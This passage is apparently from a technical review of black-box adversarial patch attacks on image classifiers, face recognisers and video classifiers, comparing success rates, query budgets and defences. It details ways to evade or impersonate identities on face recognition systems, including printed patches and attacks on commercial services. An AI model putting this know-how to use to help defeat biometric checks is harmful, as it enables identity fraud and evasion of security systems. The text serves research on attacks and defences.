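In its original tests, TPA made the classifier give a wrong label for over 99% of the pictures, and a specific chosen label almost as often. The area limits explain much of the difference from the re-test. A 20 × 20 patch covers 0.8% of the picture, while TPA's smallest patch covered 2%, and TPA could add more patches until they covered up to 16%.

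The targeted test has the same problem. The 40 × 40 patch covers 3.2% of the image, but TPA's original attacks on ResNet50 needed an average of about two and a half patches, each covering 4%. If one 4% patch was usually not enough, a 6% success rate with one smaller patch is not surprising.

But area can't be the whole explanation. White-box LOAP hit the target on 99.4% and 94.8% of the pictures, so a 40 × 40 patch that works exists for nearly all of them. TPA can't paint such a patch because it has to crop its patches from 30 fixed textures. If the textures are as large as the pictures, there are about a million possible crops, while a 40 × 40 patch with eight colours to choose from at each pixel has 8^1600 (about 10^1445) possible patterns.

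Optimizing pixels freely also requires an efficient search. LOAP with an estimated gradient has even more freedom than Patch-RS, yet in the non-targeted test it beat TPA on VGG and lost to it on ResNet. Each LOAP step uses 11 queries, so 10,000 queries allow only about 900 steps, while Patch-RS gets 10,000. In the targeted test LOAP beat TPA on both networks, which suggests that the dictionary limits TPA more there than the inefficient search limits LOAP.

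The single-patch rule puts TPA at a disadvantage because the method relies on adding patches. In the targeted test, its settings may also have weakened it. Its creators had supplied settings only for the non-targeted attack, so Croce and colleagues took the targeted ones from the published code and doubled the batch to 1,000 placements to match the larger query limit. A smaller batch with more updates might have worked better.

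TPA's stopping rule also left many queries unused. On VGG it averaged 29,934 of the 50,000 queries allowed per attack, although 95% of the attacks failed. The failed attacks therefore used at most about 31,500 queries on average, even if the successful ones used none, and left at least 18,000 unused. In the original procedure, a new agent would have used some of these on another patch.

In other ways the test favours TPA. TPA could use the whole query limit on its one patch. The query count also leaves out the work of building TPA's dictionary, which Patch-RS doesn't need.

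The experiment is therefore good evidence that TPA is the wrong choice for an attacker who can place only one small patch. It is weaker evidence against learned search in general, because the two attacks use different patches as well as different search methods. It also doesn't show which attack is better when the attacker may cover 10% of the picture with several patches.

### When two success rates are comparable

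Mahmood and Rathbun describe the conditions behind a success rate with three numbers, [w_c, w_q, w_ε]. Each is 1 if its condition applies and 0 if not. The first condition is a wrong label, the second is at most q queries, and the third is a change to the picture no larger than ε. The success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that meet every condition marked 1. Rates under [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] therefore measure different things, even on the same classifier.

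They rate PatchAttack [1, 0, 0], but its attacks had query limits, and the size and number of patches limited the area. If we measure the change by the number of altered pixels, the original non-targeted test and the re-test are both [1, 1, 1], and q is 10,000 in both. Yet on similar ResNets, TPA succeeds on 99.6% of pictures in the original test and 49.0% in the re-test. The main difference is ε, which is 16% of the picture in the original test and 0.8% in the re-test. So a fair comparison needs the same limits as well as the same three numbers.

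Two attacks held to the same limits can still differ in how they arrange the changed pixels. Eight small squares scattered over a picture can change as many pixels as one large square, but they pose a different problem for the attacker and for a defence that hides one region at a time. Mahmood and Rathbun's formula also assumes that an attack gives the same result every time, but TPA and Patch-RS both depend on random draws. Croce and colleagues therefore repeated them with five seeds and found a small spread, at most 1.5 percentage points for either attack.

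Published comparison tables often omit some of these conditions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which proposes realistic-looking patches, lists PatchAttack at 98.13% success for a 64 × 64 patch. That patch covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 picture, so the figure doesn't contradict the 49%. But the table has no column for queries, so it is hard to compare PatchAttack with the other attacks listed.

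### Which pictures go into the query average

Query counts have a similar problem, because the average depends on how researchers treat failed attacks. If an attack succeeds on a share p of the pictures, uses s queries on average when it succeeds, and uses the full limit N when it fails, the average over all pictures is

p · s + (1 − p) · N.

Croce and colleagues report both kinds of average for a related attack that changes 50 scattered pixels. On ResNet, the attack succeeded on 94.6% of the pictures, with an average of 686 queries over the successes and 1,187 over all pictures. The formula gives 0.946 × 686 + 0.054 × 10,000 = 1,189, which agrees up to rounding. The 5.4% of pictures on which the attack failed account for nearly half of the average over all pictures.

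The same formula, solved for s, shows how the choice can change a ranking. These are the non-targeted results on VGG for Patch-RS and for the version that repaints the patch with SignHunter, an existing deterministic attack:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries, all pictures | Queries, successes only (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 2,160 | 1,071 |
| SignHunter version | 82.6% | 2,479 | 895 |

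Patch-RS needs fewer queries than the learned policy when averaged over all pictures, but more when averaged over successes only. The average over successes leaves out the hard pictures on which an attack fails, so an attack that solves only easy pictures can have a low average. The choice of average can also change which victim model needs fewer queries. Over all pictures, Patch-RS needs fewer queries on VGG than on ResNet, but over successes only it needs 1,071 on VGG and about 950 on ResNet.

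For this reason Croce and colleagues average over all 500 pictures. But the formula doesn't hold for TPA, which sometimes stops before the limit, and this makes its targeted figures look better. On VGG, TPA seems to need far fewer queries than LOAP with an estimated gradient (29,934 against 44,134), but LOAP hit the target almost five times as often. If every failed TPA attack counted as 50,000 queries, TPA's average would be at least 47,450, which is higher than LOAP's. The order also reverses on ResNet.

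The right convention depends on the attacker. Ending a hopeless search early saves money for an attacker who pays per query, but it doesn't help one who needs a particular picture misclassified.

Another option is to combine queries and area into one number, as *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) does with its joint cost, the median number of queries multiplied by the median share of the image covered. With averages instead of medians, TPA's original targeted results on ResNet50 give joint costs of about 1,230 for 2% patches, 860 for 4% and 580 for 10%. The largest patches have the lowest joint cost because the queries fall faster than the area grows. In the 2026 paper's tests on the object detector YOLOS, a patch of fixed size likewise had the lowest joint cost but covered more of the image. An attacker who wants a small patch would probably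 reject that ranking, so queries and area are more useful reported separately.

### Later re-tests

In *CamoPatch* (2023), Williams and Li re-tested both attacks alongside their own, which hides a patch by painting it with 100 semi-transparent circles. They used the original code and recommended settings on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures per victim model, with one 40 × 40 patch and 10,000 queries, and counted any wrong label as a success. They report accuracy after the attack, which the table converts into success rates.

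| Victim model | TPA | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52.9% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 65.2% | 88.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 trained on adversarial examples | 48.3% | 85.6% |
| BagNet with PatchGuard, a patch defence | 67.1% | 94.2% |

Patch-RS beat TPA on all six, by 19 to 40 percentage points. Making the patch four times as large as in the 20 × 20 test raised TPA's success by only 7 points on VGG and 12 on ResNet.

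The 61% on ResNet-50 is compatible with TPA's original results, in which 4% patches covered 5.06% of the picture on average. If that average counts as zero the pictures that ResNet-50 had already misclassified, each attacked picture took about 1.7 patches on average. With at most four patches per picture, the first patch must then have been enough on between 26% and 75% of the attacked pictures.

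Patch-RS can get stuck because its search never accepts a worse position. Williams and Li's attack sometimes accepts one, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, much as the Metropolis walk behind HPA does. They found that this made almost no difference on ordinary networks but raised their attack's success by four points on the two networks trained on adversarial examples.

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from PatchAttack's, evolves the shape, position and content of irregular patches together and compares this attack with TPA and Patch-RS. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reprints these results next to those of its own attack, which covers the picture with many thin coloured rectangles. The table shows success rates on ResNet50 with 10,000 queries.

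| Attack | Any wrong label, 1% area | Any wrong label, 2% area | Chosen label, 1% area | Chosen label, 2% area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 51.0% | 57.0% | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| Patch-RS | 88.2% | 93.6% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| IMPACT | 90.0% | 96.4% | 38.4% | 57.8% |
| STROKE | 92.8% | 98.4% | 31.8% | 43.0% |

In targeted attacks, Patch-RS is only slightly ahead of TPA here. Its large lead in the targeted re-test therefore seems to depend on having 50,000 queries, enough to build a pattern for the target class pixel by pixel. A dictionary provides such a pattern from the start, so it should help most when queries are scarce.

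TPA hits the target on 15.4% of pictures here but on only 6.0% in the Sparse-RS test, even though that test allowed more area and five times the queries. The two groups must have run TPA differently, perhaps with other batch sizes or with more than one patch. TPA's average query use also differs, at 95% to 97% of the limit in the newer targeted tests, where failures seem to count as the full limit, and 60% to 63% in the older ones.

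Patch-RS's query counts also vary between research groups. When Gupta and colleagues re-ran it on ViT-B/16 with a patch covering 2% of the image, it succeeded on 94.3% of images and used 2,915 queries on average. The reprinted figures are 91.8% and 1,524 queries, a similar success rate with about half as many queries.

The STROKE results need more caution because the attack limits the average area covered across a batch of pictures, while Patch-RS has to stay within 2% on every picture. STROKE adds rectangles until the average reaches the limit, and pictures it has already fooled stop gaining rectangles but still count in the average. If 90% of the pictures change label at 1% coverage, the remaining 10% can each reach 11% coverage before the average reaches 2%, unless the cap on the number of rectangles stops them first. Part of STROKE's lead may therefore come from extra area on the hardest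 pictures.

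## Face recognition: learning position and pattern together

The attacks described so far fill a patch with ready-made textures or build it up from coloured squares, one query at a time. An attacker who has models similar to the victim can instead generate the pattern from those models' gradients and use the queries for everything else. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) use this idea in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*. An agent learns where to put the patch and how to combine several surrogate models, and the surrogates produce a pattern for that place. They tested the attack on face recognition and compared it with TPA.

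A face recogniser turns a photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two photos of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, so the system compares faces by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish verification, where the system decides whether two photos show the same person, from identification, where it searches a database for the person in a single photo.

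Wei and colleagues attacked face identification on a database of 5,752 people from two public photo collections, LFW and CelebA. The recogniser returned the person with the highest similarity, and the attacker could see that similarity score.

A non-targeted attack on a face recogniser, called dodging, succeeds if the system names anyone but the true person. A targeted attack, called impersonation, succeeds if the system names one chosen person. In this setup, the system always names the person with the highest similarity, however low it is. Many real systems also require a minimum similarity, which would make impersonation harder than in these tests and dodging easier, since dodging would also succeed if the face matched nobody.

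### Patterns that work in one place

The argument for choosing position and pattern together is based on an experiment with 1,000 face photos. Wei and colleagues first fixed a patch near a facial feature, such as an eye or an eyebrow, and optimised its pixels with gradients. The resulting patterns looked like distorted versions of the nearby feature. A patch beside the left eye looked like an eye, but not that person's, and a patch on an eyebrow looked like an eyebrow of a different shape.

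The researchers then kept each pattern fixed and tried it at every permitted position on the face. It still produced the chosen wrong identity only near its original position, and the score for that identity fell as the patch moved away.

They don't give a number for "close", but a later test in the same paper provides one. It shifted finished patches, in a version adapted for printing. Two pixels made almost no difference, but five pixels, about a fifth of the patch's shorter side, lowered dodging success from 96.65% to 79.24% on the recogniser FaceNet and from 72.09% to 53.11% on ArcFace50.

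Wei and colleagues take the finding as an argument against TPA, which they call a two-step method because its textures exist before the search starts. This is only partly fair. Yang and colleagues' agent can't make a new pattern for a position, but it chooses a patch's position and texture crop in one sequence with one reward, so it can learn that a certain crop suits a certain place. The experiment also used only patterns that gradient descent had optimised for a single position. It shows that these patterns don't transfer well to other positions, but gives little evidence about dictionary textures, which weren't made for any particular position.

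### What the agent chooses and what the surrogates paint

The patch is 25 × 30 pixels, which is 2,250 colour values. With three surrogates, Wei and colleagues' agent determines the pattern by choosing six numbers (two coordinates, a weight for each surrogate, and a step size) instead of searching over the colour values directly.

The agent is a U-Net, a network whose output has the same height and width as its input image. It takes the face photo and returns one map M_i for each of the n surrogates. The agent derives three policies from these maps.

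The position policy turns each map into probabilities with a softmax over all pixels and averages the results:

P = (1/n) · Σ_i softmax(M_i).

The attacker sets P to zero wherever the patch would cover the eyes, nose, mouth or another key feature, and draws a position from the rest. The reason for this restriction is that many systems also check whether a live person is present, for example by looking for a blink. (The defence tests don't include such a check.)

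The weight policy is a Gaussian. The weight ρ_i of surrogate i has the mean

μ_i = softmax(average of M_1, …, average of M_n)_i

and a small fixed spread, and the attacker then clips the drawn weights so that they add up to 1. The step-size policy is a list of probabilities for the 20 values 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.20, which one further layer computes from the position map.

Now the surrogates go to work. For dodging, the attacker raises

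L = Σ_i ρ_i · (1 − f_i),

where f_i is the similarity that surrogate i gives to the true person. In each of 150 steps, every pixel in the patch moves by the step size ε in whichever direction raises L, with some momentum from earlier steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so even the smallest step size lets a pixel go from black to white. For impersonation, f_i is the similarity to the target person and takes the place of 1 − f_i.

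Only then does the attacker query the victim model, once per finished patch. The reward is 1 − F for dodging and F for impersonation, where F is the victim's similarity to the true or the target person. After five patches the agent updates its parameters θ by the policy gradient

∇J ≈ (1/5) · Σ_n R_n · Σ_t ∇ ln π_t(a_t),

where n runs over the five patches, t over the three policies, and a_t is the choice drawn from policy t. The attack stops when the victim makes the intended error or after 50 rounds, so it can use at most 250 queries per face.

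Unlike PatchAttack's update, this one has no logarithm and no baseline. The similarity rewards are normally positive, so the update makes every choice the agent tries more likely, and favors good choices only slightly over bad ones. Suppose five patches leave the true person's similarity at 0.62, 0.60, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.40, giving rewards of 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.60. The fifth patch is the best, but it accounts for only 27% of the total reward, compared with an equal share of 20%. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.44 would make only the fifth choice more likely.

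Unlike TPA's agent, which probably isn't given the image it attacks, this agent takes the face image as input. But its parameters are randomly initialized for each attack, so at first it can't recognize facial features such as eyebrows.

### Results on four recognisers and a commercial service

The victims were four models with public weights (FaceNet, ArcFace34, ArcFace50 and CosFace50, where the numbers give the network's depth) and a commercial service from Tencent. The surrogates were the other three public models when the victim was a public model, and all four when it was the commercial service. The table compares the joint attack with TPA, which Wei and colleagues ran on three of the victims.

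| Aim | Victim | TPA: success | TPA: queries | Joint attack: success | Joint attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | FaceNet | 94.54% | 1,204 | 96.65% | 11 |
| | ArcFace50 | 65.44% | 1,566 | 72.09% | 27 |
| | CosFace50 | 61.43% | 1,632 | 62.50% | 23 |
| | Commercial service | – | – | 52.19% | 46 |
| Impersonation | FaceNet | 68.95% | 2,389 | 72.83% | 27 |
| | ArcFace50 | 44.00% | 3,324 | 49.50% | 36 |
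| | CosFace50 | 35.56% | 3,878 | 40.08% | 77 |
| | Commercial service | – | – | 37.56% | 91 |

The joint attack succeeded more often than TPA in every comparison, though only by one to seven percentage points, and it used 50 to 110 times fewer queries. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower rates on the commercial service to measures such as image compression.

TPA does surprisingly well here, considering that it hit the target on about 6% of ImageNet pictures in the re-test with one small patch. Averaged over the six tests, it reached about 61.6%, behind the joint attack's 65.6% but ahead of the four other rivals. The one that alternated between pattern and position averaged 55.1%, the two that optimised only the pattern averaged 42.1% and 46.8%, and the one that moved a fixed sticker around the face averaged 39.0%. Choosing both position and pattern clearly helps. It is harder to say whether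 choosing them in the same step helps, since the joint attack's four-point lead over TPA could have other causes.

Wei and colleagues also don't report which textures TPA used for faces, how many patches it could place, or its query limit. They don't give the size of the photos either, so the share of each photo that the patch covers is uncertain. A 25 × 30 patch covers 6% of a 112 × 112 photo and 3% of a 160 × 160 one.

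The same method also works on traffic signs. With two object detectors as surrogates, it made a third, NanoDet, misclassify 68.57% of signs after an average of 36 queries. When the goal was to have signs classified as one chosen sign, it succeeded in 45.62% of cases after an average of 45 queries. NanoDet still detected the signs but labeled them incorrectly, for example labeling "no U-turn" as "give way".

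### How much the learning adds

An average of 11 queries, or 2.2 rounds at five queries per round, leaves the policy almost no time to learn. The published algorithm checks for success at the end of a round, so the average successful patch came from a policy that had been updated only once or twice. A search that learned nothing and had a one-in-eleven chance of success on each draw would also need 11 queries on average.

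The surrogates seem to matter far more. Wei and colleagues repeated the dodging attack with one surrogate at a time, keeping the agent and query limit the same and changing only the model used to generate the patch.

| Victim | Weakest single surrogate | Best single surrogate | All available surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 84.97% | 89.37% | 96.65% |
| ArcFace34 | 13.21% | 61.05% | 72.86% |
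| ArcFace50 | 16.89% | 60.51% | 72.09% |
| CosFace50 | 11.47% | 33.45% | 62.50% |
| Commercial service | 10.37% | 38.20% | 52.19% |

FaceNet was the weakest surrogate for every victim except itself. When it was the only surrogate, the agent failed on more than four in five faces even with up to 250 queries, because searching over positions and step sizes did not make up for patterns that didn't transfer.

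The ablation supports the same conclusion. With equal surrogate weights and a fixed step size, so that the agent learned only the position, the average success rate was 69.80%. If that average covers dodging on the four public models, the comparable figure for the full attack is 76%, so learning the weights and step size added about six percentage points. The number of queries stayed about the same.

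The learning's remaining possible contribution is choosing where to put the patch. Depending on the victim, 43% to 58% of the patches ended up between the eyebrows and another 25% to 40% on the forehead. These percentages don't show that the agent learned where to put patches, because the attack stops at its first success, and random draws would pile up in the same spots if those are where patches work. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, found the same sensitive area with a forehead patch and no agent. Trimming the patch's lower edge, just above the eyebrows, removed nearly all of its effect, while trimming the top did little.

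They also show that FaceNet is easy to fool. They pasted an unrelated person's forehead over each subject's own, with no optimisation and no queries, and FaceNet no longer matched 68.2% of the LFW faces to their owners. ArcFace failed on only 5.7%. They tested verification rather than identification, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with Wei and colleagues'. Still, the 96.65% in 11 queries was against FaceNet, the easiest to fool of the five models attacked.

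GenAP, one of the rivals that optimise only the pattern, shows roughly what surrogates achieve without any search. It trains a pattern on surrogates, pastes it over the eyes and eyebrows, and never queries the victim. Wei and colleagues report that its dodging rates are 58.50% on FaceNet, 57.00% on ArcFace50 and 56.50% on CosFace50. The joint attack's rate is 38 points higher on FaceNet, but only 15 points higher on ArcFace50 and 6 on CosFace50. For impersonation, the gains are 44, 22 and 16 points. But GenAP makes one attempt per face and the joint attack makes up to 250, so some of the gain would come from the extra attempts even without learning.

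Wei and colleagues didn't run the simple control of drawing positions, weights and step sizes at random, with the same surrogates and the same limit of 250 queries.

The closest thing to it comes from a follow-up by the same laboratory. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, keep the pattern fixed, usually a cartoon sticker, and look only for positions. They found that the positions where a sticker works overlap heavily between face recognisers, so they trained a network on a surrogate to predict them for a new face. One version of their attack draws positions at random from this prediction. Another, DOP-DTA, adjusts the prediction with queries to the victim as it goes. On identification the results were:

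| Victim | Random draws: success | Adjusted draws: success |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| ArcFace | 38.0% | 59.5% |
| CosFace | 43.3% | 60.7% |

FaceNet was probably the surrogate here, as it was in the other main tests. If so, random draws did as well as adjusted ones only where the prediction already fitted the victim. On the other two victims, adapting added about 20 points. This is decent evidence that learning from queries can help on a face, but DOP-DTA had up to 500 queries.

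Learning may well matter in the joint attack on the harder victims. Successful impersonations took 77 queries on CosFace50 and 91 on the commercial service, or 15 to 18 rounds, which gives the policy some time to improve. Learning probably contributes very little on FaceNet.

These query averages cover only successful attacks. The 2023 follow-up appears to divide all queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. For the position-only sticker attack RHDE, it reports the same identification success rates as the 2022 paper but four to five times as many queries. In one test, it reports 62,018 queries for an attack limited to 500 per face. That attack's success rate was 0.8%, or 124 failures for each success, and 124 × 500 is 62,000. Counted this way, with 250 queries for each failure, the joint attack needs about 20 queries per successful dodge on FaceNet, 450 per impersonation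 on CosFace50 and 510 per impersonation on the commercial service. These counts are still much lower than TPA's, which would also rise.

Attacks can also reach a low query count without surrogates. PATCH-BANDIT, the attack on object detectors in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, chooses position, texture and size using only queries and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It suppressed the detector's original top class on 77.5% of images with a median of 49 queries and a patch area of 8.3%. But suppressing one class is easier than impersonation, and the median does not show how many queries the hardest images needed.

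An attacker with more queries can also build on the surrogates' patch. Wei and colleagues kept the finished patch's position and refined its pixels by estimating gradients from queries. On FaceNet, this raised the impersonation success rate from 72.83% to 87.37%, using 1,311 queries. The same refinement from a random start reached 50.52% and took 2,874 queries. So with a query budget like TPA's, a surrogate's pattern was a much better starting point than noise.

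### Defences

Wei and colleagues tested the dodging attack against three defences that try to find and neutralise a patch before recognition. Local Gradients Smoothing is the filter that TPA also got past. DW blocks out regions where the saliency map has dense clusters. Februus removes the region that Grad-CAM marks as most influential and repaints it. The last row gives the results after adversarial training, which retrains the victim model on patched faces.

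| Defence | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65% | 72.09% | 62.50% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 95.64% | 64.52% | 56.82% |
| Februus | 93.28% | 66.22% | 46.88% |
| DW | 81.71% | 46.10% | 45.45% |
| Adversarial training | 93.96% | 72.71% | 59.72% |

They conclude that these methods can't effectively weaken the attack. That holds for FaceNet, but DW stopped more than a third of the attacks that had worked on ArcFace50, and Februus stopped a quarter of those on CosFace50. They don't report how the defences affect recognition of ordinary faces, so it is hard to say whether anyone would want to use them.

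Their explanation is that an object classifier's decision can depend on one small region, while a face recogniser uses the whole face, so a patch barely shifts the model's attention and is hard to detect with a saliency map. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports the opposite: its patches drew nearly all of the model's attention away from the rest of the face. The patches and models differ, so both observations may be right. But the explanation can't be true of face patches in general, and DW, which relies on saliency, was the most effective of the three filters.

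Adversarial training did almost nothing against the joint attack. It worked well against GDPA, a white-box attack whose generator network also chooses both position and pattern. On ArcFace50, it cut GDPA's success rate by 75 points to 13.30%. Wei and colleagues argue that GDPA's patches are easy to learn because it repeatedly places them on the eyes, nose and mouth, while their own can appear anywhere else on the face. The comparison also favours their attack because they apparently reused the same GDPA generator after the retraining, whereas the joint attack ran a new search against the retrained model.

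The 2023 follow-up suggests that adversarial training fails only when the training patches lack variety. It drew training positions from distributions that the attacker's network predicted and kept updating as the victim learned. This training cut DOP-DTA's success from 83.0% to 6.0% on FaceNet and from 53.2% to 1.4% on ArcFace, and the retrained models made no errors on unpatched faces. On ArcFace, random placement during training did nearly as well, cutting success to 2.2%. These tests used only fixed patterns such as stickers. Nobody seems to have tested the defence against the harder case of patterns that surrogates optimise for each position.

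### Printed patches in front of a camera

For the physical tests, Wei and colleagues printed patches that had already succeeded digitally and filmed people wearing them. The success rate is the share of video frames with the intended error, and it doesn't include faces on which the digital search failed. With the face turned to the camera, dodging succeeded in 100% of frames on FaceNet, 75.29% on ArcFace34, 61.95% on CosFace50 and 33.16% on the commercial service. Impersonation succeeded in 83.33%, 65.08%, 46.71% and 25.23% of frames, respectively.

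The next table shows how the rates change with pose, distance and light.

| Condition | Dodging, FaceNet | Impersonation, FaceNet | Impersonation, ArcFace34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100.00% | 83.33% | 65.08% |
| Head turned 25° sideways | 92.31% | 70.23% | 54.17% |
| Head turned 45° sideways | 36.36% | 35.75% | 23.81% |
| Head tilted 15° up or down | 87.50% | 62.50% | 57.14% |
| Different distance | 97.06% | 88.24% | 60.71% |
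| Different light | 99.79% | 41.38% | 41.81% |

Turning the head by 45° weakened every attack, as expected, since the pattern was optimised on the surrogates for one view. Changing the light made no difference to dodging on FaceNet but halved the success rate of impersonation. Wei and colleagues note that when impersonation failed, the model often still identified the wearer as someone else, though not as the target. A change of colour or contrast presumably spoils the resemblance to the target long before it makes the wearer recognisable again.

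The angle results suggest a defence that views the face from more than one side. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) develops one in which a learning agent changes the viewpoint, and tests it against both dodging and impersonation. Its designers had to limit how far the agent could turn, because otherwise it could have found an angle that hid the patch.

### Later attacks on faces

Newer attacks still use surrogates or something similar, but most no longer use an agent. *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate a patch in the form of a face mask, steering it away from the wearer's features and towards the target's. On LFW, it reports impersonation rates of 98.00% on ArcFace, 93.20% on CosFace and 95.00% on FaceNet, with 25 to 47 queries on average. It lists Wei and colleagues' attack at 49.50%, 40.08% and 72.83% on the same models.

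The two attacks in that comparison were not tested under the same conditions. The figures for the older attack are identical to those in the 2022 paper, including the query counts. They can't come from the 500 pairs of faces that Wang and colleagues used to test their own attack, because 49.50% of 500 is 247.5. SAP-DIFF also needs the victim's embeddings, not just a score. Its algorithm takes the gradient of a loss that includes the victim's output, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how a black-box attacker would get that gradient. Against commercial services, they could only craft patches on public models and rely on them to transfer. With three such models combined, the patches reached 75.50% on Face++, 19.50% on iFLYTEK and 5.50% on Aliyun. For services that return only scores, they suggest adding reinforcement learning, which would bring the method closer to the 2022 one.

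Kaznacheev and colleagues searched for a universal patch that anyone can wear. Their search starts from a blank forehead patch, tries 32 random gray blobs at a time, and keeps whichever lowers the similarity most. It takes roughly 10,000 queries to an ArcFace model but only has to be run once. The patch made ArcFace reject 80.7% of genuine LFW matches and made FaceNet, which the search never queried, reject 86.4%. In videos of ten people, it caused misidentification in 63% to 72% of frames on ArcFace and 92% to 99% on FaceNet. An attacker who wants to hide many people from one recogniser would need fewer queries this way than with a new search for each face, but the patch can't make anyone look like a chosen person.

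*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest fixed query budget against a hardened commercial system, though it uses generated face images rather than a patch. The attacker sends 100 face images, chosen in advance, and records the system's score for how similar each one is to the target person. Different face recognisers arrange faces in much the same way, so the scores show roughly where the target lies in a surrogate's embedding space, and a second network turns this location into a face. On Amazon Rekognition, at the confidence threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for police work, the generated faces passed as the target 92.8% of the time. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded 13.9% of the time at the lower threshold of 90.

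This attack has no policy and uses no feedback from one query to the next. It relies on a good surrogate and a hundred measurements, but the attacker must be able to submit a whole generated image. A person standing in front of a camera has to wear something instead, and commercial systems have resisted wearable attacks better. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to avoid recognition, identifies transfer to unknown commercial systems without any queries as a central unsolved problem for wearable attacks.

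## Video: several moving text patches placed by one agent

A video classifier labels the action in a short clip, such as "surfing" or "billiards". A patch attack on it must cover many frames, and viewers would notice a square that stays on screen for the whole clip. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore disguise their patches as bullet-screen comments, which are viewers' remarks that scroll across the picture on some video sites. Their attack is non-targeted and score-based. One agent places all the comments together, whereas TPA trains a new agent for every patch it adds.

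### How the comments get onto the video

A captioning model describes the first frame of the clip, and every comment shows that caption in white letters. Each comment moves one pixel to the left per frame across the 16 frames the victim model receives. Its position in the first frame therefore determines its position in the others, so the agent doesn't have to search each frame separately.

The comments are partly transparent. A pixel with value x under a comment of colour p becomes

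(p · α + x · (255 − α)) / 255,

where α runs from 127 to 255. Under white letters, a dark gray pixel with value 100 becomes 177 at the lowest setting and pure white at the highest.

For each comment, the agent samples a horizontal position, a vertical position and α. An LSTM like the one in PatchAttack samples all 3m values for m comments in one sequence. Four comments need twelve values, the same number as MPA's three rectangles. The design is closer to MPA than to TPA because MPA's agent also places all its rectangles before it receives a reward.

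Joint placement lets the agent move the first comment after it has learned how the whole arrangement scores, while a TPA patch stays where it is once its agent has finished. But the attacker has to fix the number of comments in advance, so an easy video gets four comments even if one would be enough. The search is also partly redundant because all the comments carry the same text. Swapping two of them gives the same video, so 24 different sequences describe each arrangement of four.

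### A penalty that hardly matters

The reward is

r = ln(1 − y) − λ · IoU,

where IoU (intersection over union) is the area where comments overlap divided by the total area they cover. Chen and colleagues want to keep the comments apart so that viewers can still follow the video.

λ is 0.001 and IoU can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.001. Lowering the true class's score from 0.999 to 0.998 raises the first term by 0.69, about 700 times the maximum penalty. Values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 gave fooling rates between 76.2% and 80.2%, a difference of four videos out of 101.

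The stopping rule keeps the comments apart, because the attack counts as a success only if the victim model makes a mistake and no comments overlap. Otherwise the search continues until the queries run out. If several placements in a batch qualify, the attacker keeps the one that covers the least of the picture's visually prominent area.

### Why more comments stop helping

Chen and colleagues varied the number of comments in an attack on C3D, a network that applies convolutions across space and time. They used one video from each of the 101 action classes in the UCF-101 collection.

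| Comments | Videos fooled | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.3% | 4.1% | 9,084 |
| 3 | 72.3% | 5.5% | 8,089 |
| 4 | 79.2% | 7.3% | 7,005 |
| 5 | 79.2% | 8.9% | 7,292 |
| 6 | 73.3% | 10.0% | 8,233 |

Adding comments helps at first because they cover more of the picture, but the ban on overlap then becomes harder to satisfy. Two comments form one pair that could overlap, four form six pairs, and six form fifteen. Suppose any two randomly placed comments overlap 10% of the time, independently of the others. Then 53% of random arrangements of four comments are free of overlap, but only 21% of arrangements of six, so most of the agent's six-comment draws would be unusable even when they fool the victim.

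A longer sequence is also harder to learn, since a single reward has to train 18 draws instead of 12. But overlap alone can produce the decline. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the font but kept four comments, and so the same number of draws, the fooling rate rose from 78.2% at size 7 to 82.1% at size 11, then fell to 76.2% at size 13. The best number of comments is less certain than the pattern, because the results for four and six comments differ by only six videos.

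The agent updates its policy after every 500 queries, so the average of 7,005 queries comes to about 14 updates. This average includes both short successful searches and long failed ones. Across the five rows, each extra percentage point of failures adds about 170 queries to the average. If a successful search takes about the same number of queries regardless of the number of comments, it takes roughly 3,600, or seven updates, and a failed one takes about 20,000. Chen and colleagues mention a query limit but don't give its value, and 20,000 would fit their numbers.

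### Results on six tests

The main experiment used four comments, with two videos per class from the action-video datasets UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The victim models were C3D; LRCN, which passes features from single frames to an LSTM; and I3D-Slow, which processes frames at a low rate. Chen and colleagues attacked only videos that the victim classified correctly. They compared the agent's comments with randomly placed comments and with a white square, which they call PatchAttack.

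| Videos | Victim | Comments: fooled | Area | Queries | Square: fooled | Area | Queries | Random comments: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | C3D | 90.1% | 7.5% | 4,273 | 73.3% | 16.9% | 7,299 | 68.8% |
| UCF-101 | LRCN | 99.5% | 5.5% | 1,673 | 97.4% | 14.0% | 1,166 | 97.4% |
| UCF-101 | I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 5.8% | 1,673 | 92.1% | 14.6% | 2,480 | 89.6% |
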